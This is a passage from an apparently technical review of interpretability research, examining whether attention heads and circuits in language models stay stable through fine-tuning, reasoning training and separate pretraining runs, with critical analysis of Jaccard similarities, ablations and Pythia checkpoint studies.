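Edges can look less stable than nodes simply because there are more of them. Suppose every node has 100 possible edges, and two circuits each contain a random 5 percent of all edges. A node is missing from a circuit only if none of its edges were chosen, which has a probability of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. The two circuits would share almost all their nodes but only about 5 percent of their edges. Real edges aren't random, because high-scoring ones cluster around the same nodes, but a node still stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does.

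The cut-off at the top 5 percent of edges adds to this, as cut-offs do for lists of heads. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary when the model doesn't change. They used the same family of edge-scoring methods on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. Resampling the examples gave circuits with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561. For two circuits of equal size, this means 28 percent of each circuit's edges are missing from the other. New datasets and rephrased prompts gave similarities of about 0.8.

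These figures may not carry over to Pythia, because some of the circuits were tiny, with only 3 to 33 edges in those listed for the instruction-tuned Llama. Some of the variation also comes from the scoring method, since *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a less noisy score that gave equal or greater overlap between samples.

Wang, Hu and colleagues used the same held-out problems throughout training, so resampling can't directly explain the changes between checkpoints. But if many edges enter or leave the circuit when the examples change, their scores must be close to the cut-off, and small, unimportant changes in the weights could also move them across it.

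Their own robustness test could have served as a baseline. They altered between 10 and 90 percent of the problems, for example by changing 7+12 to 7+15, searched for the circuit again and calculated the Jaccard similarity of its edges to the original's. Circuits in the base and fine-tuned models were more stable than those in a network with random weights. However, they didn't compare this instability with the changes during training. For circuits of equal size, a Jaccard similarity of $J$ corresponds to a change rate of

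$$\frac{2(1-J)}{1+J}$$

if additions and removals both count as changes. If altering the problems gave a similarity of 0.7, for instance, it would have changed as many edges as training with an edge rate of 35 percent per interval.

There is some evidence that the changes weren't all noise. The number of changed edges fell from each interval to the next as accuracy improved, whereas constant noise would have kept it level. But smaller weight updates late in training could also have caused this fall.

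Even a large change in edges doesn't show that the old circuit is gone. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits in GPT-2 that each completed the name task with 100 percent accuracy when the rest of the model was disabled. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. The search penalised overlap, which partly explains the low figure. In 20 searches without the penalty, each from a different random start, an edge found in any of the circuits was in only three of them on average.

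A search could therefore return different edges after fine-tuning even if the base model's circuit still worked. Running that circuit in the fine-tuned model, with everything else disabled, would test whether it does.

### Using the edge changes to guide training

Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether the edge changes were useful. They compared the circuits before and after fine-tuning and picked the five layers whose edges had changed most. They then trained the original model again, using rank-32 corrections in those five layers and rank-8 corrections in the others. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of standard low-rank training at rank 16, which trains slightly more parameters, and with that of the same method applied to five random layers.

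| Task | Standard | Random layers | Layers with most edge changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 96.9 |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 68.3 | 63.7 | 70.6 |
| Multiplication and division | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Number sequences | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiples | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 86.3 | 84.8 | 88.7 |

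The average gain over standard training is 2.46 percentage points, though it is reported as 2.46 percent. Number sequences account for 40 percent of the total gain across the nine tasks, and the average gain on the other eight is 1.7 points.

The comparison with random layers is more informative because it holds the number of trained parameters fixed. The chosen layers did 4 points better on average, so the edge changes seem to identify layers where extra training capacity helps. *Navigating by Old Maps* similarly found that choosing weights from the circuit after fine-tuning worked better than choosing them at random.

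But differences in learning rate could explain part of the gain. On number sequences, the chosen layers had a learning rate of 0.0006, twice that of standard training. Wang, Hu and colleagues don't give the rate for the random layers.

The method also requires fine-tuning the model once just to find the layers. Combining the circuits for the two separate operations partly avoided this for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. Accuracy was 65.5 percent with layers chosen this way, 67.2 percent with layers chosen from the two-step circuit itself and 62.3 percent with random layers.

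### New heads in reasoning models

*Thinking Sparks!* makes the stronger claim that training a model to reason creates new specialised heads. The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose circuit for competition mathematics problems contained 56 heads. The researchers then counted the heads that appeared in the circuit only after further training. The supervised fine-tuning used written reasoning and was meant to approximate distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger model.

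| Training | New heads in the circuit |
|---|---|
| Distillation | 32 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning on a large mathematics dataset | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning on school word problems | 20 |

During supervised fine-tuning, about half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. During reinforcement learning, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the model's reward. This difference might be due to the kind of training, but it might also be due to the learning rate, which was 40 times as high in the main supervised run as in the main reinforcement learning run.

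The new heads are hard to interpret because of how the researchers built the circuits. They contrasted the opening words of the starting model's answers, such as "To determine the", with those of the reasoning models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". The new heads may therefore help to produce the style of a reasoning model, whether or not they help to solve the problem.

Heads can also enter a circuit without any training. Qwen3 8B can answer with or without writing out its reasoning, depending on the prompt. Its circuit contained many more heads when reasoning was off, although the weights were the same.

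Ablation gave mixed results. In the distilled 1.5B model, disabling a few of the new heads lowered the score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, from 30.0 to 26.6, or about one problem. In the distilled 7B model, disabling new heads raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3. Neither test included random heads for comparison.

Disabling about ten of the heads that appeared in the circuit during supervised fine-tuning reduced every score almost to zero. But the comparison score, 56.0 on a set of mathematics problems, is the starting model's. If the researchers disabled the heads in that model, as the score suggests, the heads were already essential before fine-tuning, which only added them to the circuit.

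Heads that leave a circuit may also come back. In the study of science questions by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, the circuit contained 63.5 percent of the original heads after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning and 59.0 percent after two. Reinforcement learning continued from the supervised model, and the share rose to 69.8 percent after one epoch and 72.5 percent after two, so some heads seem to have returned. However, the rise between the two reinforcement learning epochs is only about eight heads and could be noise.

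Other work found that training made circuits smaller or used existing heads. In *Circuit Condensation*, ordinary low-rank fine-tuning roughly halved the size of the circuits that the same search found, though it also made the models worse at predicting general text. *RECAP* (2026) trained vision-language models to look back at the image as they reason. This concentrated their attention to the image in fewer of the existing heads and recruited no new ones.

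*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied prompts that contain an empty reasoning block, which signals the model to answer without reasoning. Only five to seven heads in each model put at least 10 percent of their attention on this block. Reinforcement learning changed the models' behaviour through the same heads that had carried this signal before.

The best evidence of recruitment comes from *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026). The task was to follow a chain in which each line depends on an earlier one, its parent. Before fine-tuning, some heads in Ouro, a model that runs its layers several times, mostly attended no further back than the parent. After a small low-rank update, they read much further along the chain. For three of these heads, scores for longer reads rose from at most 0.02 to between 0.78 and 1.06.

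Ablation confirmed that a trained Qwen3 8B relied on both kinds of head. On chains of 12 lines, disabling eight longer-reading heads lowered accuracy from 87 to 68 percent, while disabling eight random heads left it at 87 percent. Disabling ten parent-reading heads lowered accuracy to 46 percent, compared with 79 percent for ten random heads from the same layers. The model therefore still needed the parent-reading heads, even with the longer-reading heads in place.

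### An old ability under a thin change

A model can also seem to lose an ability it still has. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small transformers that they had trained to count letters in artificial strings. In one version, 99.9 percent of the counting examples asked for the number of a's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that always contained one more b than a.

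The model could get these right by counting the a's and adding one. For a string with four a's and five b's, this gives 5. But the fine-tuned model failed on strings that didn't follow the pattern. It also stopped giving the right number of a's when asked.

After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and reduced its accuracy at counting b's. Jain and colleagues call the removed part a "wrapper" around the old ability. A simple classifier could still recover the number of a's from the model's internal vectors.

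They found signs of the same thing in models that write short stories. They trained six models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Two of the six started this second round of training with twists in 12 percent of their stories, the same as the control. After 30 steps, these two wrote twists in 56 and 44 percent of their stories, compared with 31 percent for the control. After 300 steps, the figures were 69 and 81 percent, compared with 44 percent for the control.

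Preference tuning can have a similar effect in ordinary language models. *Many Biases, One Circuit* cites Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that the tuning bypassed an ability learned in pretraining but did not remove it.

The pruning experiment concerned neurons, not attention heads. Jain and colleagues examined attention more directly in transformers whose weights they had compiled from a known program. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, these models still attended to the letter they had originally counted.

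### What seems to decide the outcome

How well the base model can already do the task probably matters. *Thinking Sparks!* repeated its experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, which is weaker at mathematics than the Qwen model. After 500 steps, reinforcement learning had recruited many more heads in Llama than in Qwen, even though the learning rate was only a fifth as high. The researchers suggest that Llama's weaker starting ability was responsible, but the two models differ in many other ways. The addition problems used by Wang, Hu and colleagues would allow a cleaner test, because the same model's starting accuracy ranges from 9.9 to 46.9 percent depending only on the size of the numbers.

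Pretraining can also determine which mechanism a model learns during fine-tuning. When Jain and colleagues included more examples of counting b's in pretraining, the model usually learned to count them properly during fine-tuning, as long as the number of a's failed to predict the answer in some of the fine-tuning strings. When b-counting examples were rare in pretraining, the model tended to rely on the number of a's.

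A higher learning rate makes deeper changes more likely. In the compiled transformers, attention moved away from the original letter only when the learning rate was high and the training strings contained no shortcut.

It seems to matter less whether training updates all the weights or only a low-rank correction. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that low-rank training moved the weights about a seventh as much as full training in a reinforcement learning experiment. Yet Wang, Hu and colleagues found very similar circuit changes with both methods, and edges changed more than nodes in both cases. In the box experiments by Prakash and colleagues, the two methods produced circuits of the same size. But in the arithmetic experiments, IA3, which trains fewer parameters than the low-rank updates, changed fewer nodes and edges.

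The conclusion also depends on whether researchers compare heads or connections. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared both in models before and after instruction tuning, using prompts that contradict what the model has memorised. The same heads remained important, and intervening on them still affected the answer. The top 50 connections had a similarity of 0.539 between the two versions of Gemma and 0.389 between those of Qwen, which correspond to 35 and 28 shared connections if these are Jaccard similarities. Llama's connections were more stable.

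The paper calls a circuit rewired only if the similarity is below 0.3, so none of the three qualified. Gemma's figure is close to the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found by resampling examples without training, so it may not reflect a change in the model. Qwen's is lower, but to tell whether instruction tuning changed its connections, we would need to know the similarity that resampling alone produces for the same model and prompts.

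## Do models trained separately develop the same heads?

Fine-tuning usually leaves a base model's strongest heads in place. This may be because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them only slightly, or because the task requires those heads, so any model that learned it would develop them. Models trained from separate random starts help decide between these explanations, because they can learn the same tasks without inheriting weights from one another.

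### A correlation below 0.1

The head scores of different model families correlated below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to "distinct pretraining recipes". But this correlation compares each head with the one in the same position in the other model, and Li and Shen show that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary.

Even a perfect copy of a model can fail this test. Suppose 40 of a model's 1,024 heads score 0.5, with four in each of ten layers, and the rest score zero. If someone shuffles the heads within each layer, the copy computes exactly the same function. Its expected correlation with the original is the share of the variation in scores that lies between layers:

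$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{layer averages})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{head scores})} \approx \frac{0.00084}{0.0094} \approx 0.09$$

A correlation below 0.1 is therefore about what we would expect even if the two families retrieve information in the same way, so it doesn't show that they retrieve it differently.

Comparisons that ignore head numbers are more informative. Wu and colleagues found a small set of retrieval heads in every model family they tested. However, *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* found that most heads in its OLMo model carried some retrieval signal, while most heads in its Qwen model scored exactly zero. The study covered only four models, so this difference may not hold for the two families in general. The comparison of company filings also avoided head numbers, and it found that how much disabling a task's heads hurt one model was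 a poor guide to how much it hurt another.

The number of retrieval heads may be more predictable than their share of the total. Tokui and colleagues compared three designs and found similar numbers of retrieval heads in each after longer-context training, although these made up 7 percent of the scored heads in the narrow-head models and 26 percent in the wide-head ones. This hints that the task influences how many heads retrieve, even if it doesn't determine which ones, but there were only three runs per design.

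### Retraining the same model 50 times

Model families differ in their data, size and design as well as their random starts. Bali and colleagues isolated the effect of the random start by changing only that between training runs of the same configuration. Their 26 configurations were small transformers with 2 to 12 layers, and some had no feed-forward blocks. They trained each configuration 50 times, except for two versions of GPT-2 small, which they trained five times each.

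To get around the arbitrary numbering, they compared each head with every head in the same layer of another copy and kept the best match. Let $A_h^m(p)$ be the full grid of attention weights that head $h$ in copy $m$ produces on prompt $p$. With $N$ copies and a set of prompts $P$, the head's stability is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \ne m} \max_j \left[ \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\!\left(A_h^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\right) \right]$$

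where $j$ runs over the heads in that layer of copy $n$. If a head's best match has a similarity of 0.9 in one copy and 0.5 in another, its stability is 0.7.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The last layers were more stable than the middle ones. Stability averages degrees of similarity, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 percent of heads reappeared.

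When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, stability rose only slightly. The best match for most heads was still in the same layer, although for middle-layer heads it was more often in a neighbouring one. A given kind of head therefore forms at a fairly predictable depth, but not at a predictable position within the layer.

Some of the dip in the middle layers may come from the measure. Bali and colleagues compared heads within a single model and found that those in early and late layers resembled one another, while those in middle layers were more distinct. A head in a layer where all the heads look alike will have a good match in any copy, even if no head there has the same role. Subtracting each head's similarity to its closest neighbour in its own model could correct for this. The method also allows several heads to match the same head in another copy, so a missing role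 doesn't always lower the score.

### Depth, prompt length and weight decay

Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In the models with 8 and 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 percent of the way up the network. Retrieval heads in large models tend to be in this region too. However, the deepest model in the study had 12 layers, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds in a model with 32.

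Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues suggest that this is because attention can vary more over longer prompts. But the measure itself is biased towards higher scores on short prompts, because the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention is the same in every head. For example, if one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the previous one, they match only on the first token. Their similarity is then 0.20 on a five-token prompt and 0.02 on a 50-token prompt.

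The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, substantially affected how stable heads were. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Bali and colleagues therefore retrained every configuration with AdamW, an optimizer that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay). Stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward blocks, while the models' ability to predict text hardly changed. The retraining result is better evidence than the correlation because it comes from changing the training. It also means that the runs without AdamW may exaggerate how unstable heads are in models that use it, such as those of Tokui and colleagues.

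### Are the unstable heads important?

Bali and colleagues zeroed each head in one copy of each configuration and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In deeper layers, removing the heads that varied more between copies tended to worsen predictions more. They conclude that the most important heads may be the hardest to find again in another copy.

The evidence for this is weak. The paper describes the correlations within each layer as "small and somewhat noisy", and with eight heads in a layer, a correlation must be above about 0.71 or below about -0.71 to be statistically significant. Zero ablation also has the problems described earlier, since it removes constant outputs and can trigger self-repair.

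The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which would help to explain how copies with different heads can make similar predictions. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with centered kernel alignment, which compares how closely two models agree on which prompts are similar. Its scores aren't directly comparable with scores based on attention weights.

The study provides little evidence about retrieval heads in particular. Its largest model had 124 million parameters, and its main prompts were only about 15 to 80 tokens long, too short to test whether heads can fetch a fact from thousands of tokens back. The study also compared heads only by their attention patterns, so it could not detect a difference like the one in head G in the law-firm example.

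### Same time, different layer

EleutherAI released its Pythia models with many checkpoints, so researchers can watch heads form during training. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine random starts for each size. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, at every size. Their location varied more, and in the smallest model, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4.

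*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same split for a different ability, distinguishing the meanings of ambiguous words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". In all nine versions of the smallest Pythia model, this ability improved sharply at similar points in training. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the versions and in layer 4 in the rest.

These findings aren't fully independent, because both studies used the same nine models. Some of the heads may even be the same, since the clarifying word usually comes just before the ambiguous one. Still, the models had the same design and saw the same data in the same order, so if the task allowed only one solution, the key head should have formed in the same layer each time.

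### When heads change but the algorithm stays

Roles can also move between heads within a single pretraining run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. They searched for circuits for four simple tasks, including the name task.

In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 9 in layer 5 was the main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role late in training, just as head 0 in layer 11 was taking it on. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly level despite these changes.

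To test whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the name task into three steps: detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it, and promoting the right name or lowering the wrong one. At each checkpoint, they searched again for the heads of each type and calculated

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of disabling the expected heads}}{\text{effect of disabling every component that could act at this step}}$$

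The share is the drop in the margin between the two names when the expected heads are disabled, divided by the drop when every component that could act there is disabled. If the drops are 1.5 and 2, the share is 75 percent. Across models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, above 70 percent for the circuit's last step and generally above 50 percent for the other steps.

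This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm stayed the same while individual heads changed. But a share just above 50 percent leaves a lot unexplained, so parts of the computation outside this outline could have changed. The tasks were also simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

Even on the name task, the models' solutions weren't identical. Pythia 160M didn't use the heads that detect duplicate tokens, while other Pythia models did. Copy-suppression heads helped in Pythia by lowering the wrong name's score, but in GPT-2 they lowered the right name's score.

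Larger models generally kept more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next, though the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed substantially even late in training. *Start Making Sense(s)* describes a similar change, which it calls "passing the baton", in its smallest model. Disabling head 1 in layer 3 did more harm early in training, and disabling head 2 in the same layer did more harm later.

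### Inherited or required?

A model works equally well with its heads in any order, so the task can't explain why a role stays with the same head. Nearly all the original retrieval heads in the models of Tokui and colleagues kept their role after longer-context training. That is far more than expected by chance if training had rebuilt retrieval from scratch, because the new heads could then have formed in any position. Mostly the same heads also emerged with the attention matrices frozen, as expected if the shared starting point determined the outcome.

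Direct comparisons of weights also support inheritance. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared one block from each of three models before and after post-training. The attention weights had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to 1.000. Shuffling the heads of the later version reduced the similarity to between 0.07 and 0.15. The heads therefore stayed in their original slots with almost their original weights.

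Heads with almost the same weights can still behave differently. Two matrices of equal norm with a cosine similarity of 0.999 differ by about 4.5 percent of that norm, and a change that small could matter if it is concentrated in a direction the head relies on. Inheriting weights makes a head likely to keep its role but doesn't guarantee it.

Two earlier results don't fit the idea that a task requires particular heads. When Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 to give the wrong name, largely the same heads carried out the reversed task. In Pythia 160M, the heads performing the task changed even though the task did not.

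In Pythia 160M, heads lost their roles during training even though each checkpoint inherited its weights from the one before. Inheritance preserves a head's role only if training makes small enough changes to the relevant weights and the head's input. The number of training tokens alone doesn't determine the size of these changes. Most of Hunyuan-A13B's top retrieval heads lasted through continued pretraining two-thirds as long as Pythia's whole training. Hunyuan-A13B's far larger size, or the fact that it had already finished its main pretraining, could have made its heads more stable.

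The task still strongly influences which kinds of head form. Separately trained models repeatedly develop heads that copy, retrieve or attend to the previous token, often at similar depths and stages of training. The best explanation for why heads persist is that pretraining creates a useful kind of head in a partly arbitrary place, and fine-tuning tends to leave it there while its function is still useful for the new data. When the new data require something else, as with the wrong names, the head can stay in place and change its effect.
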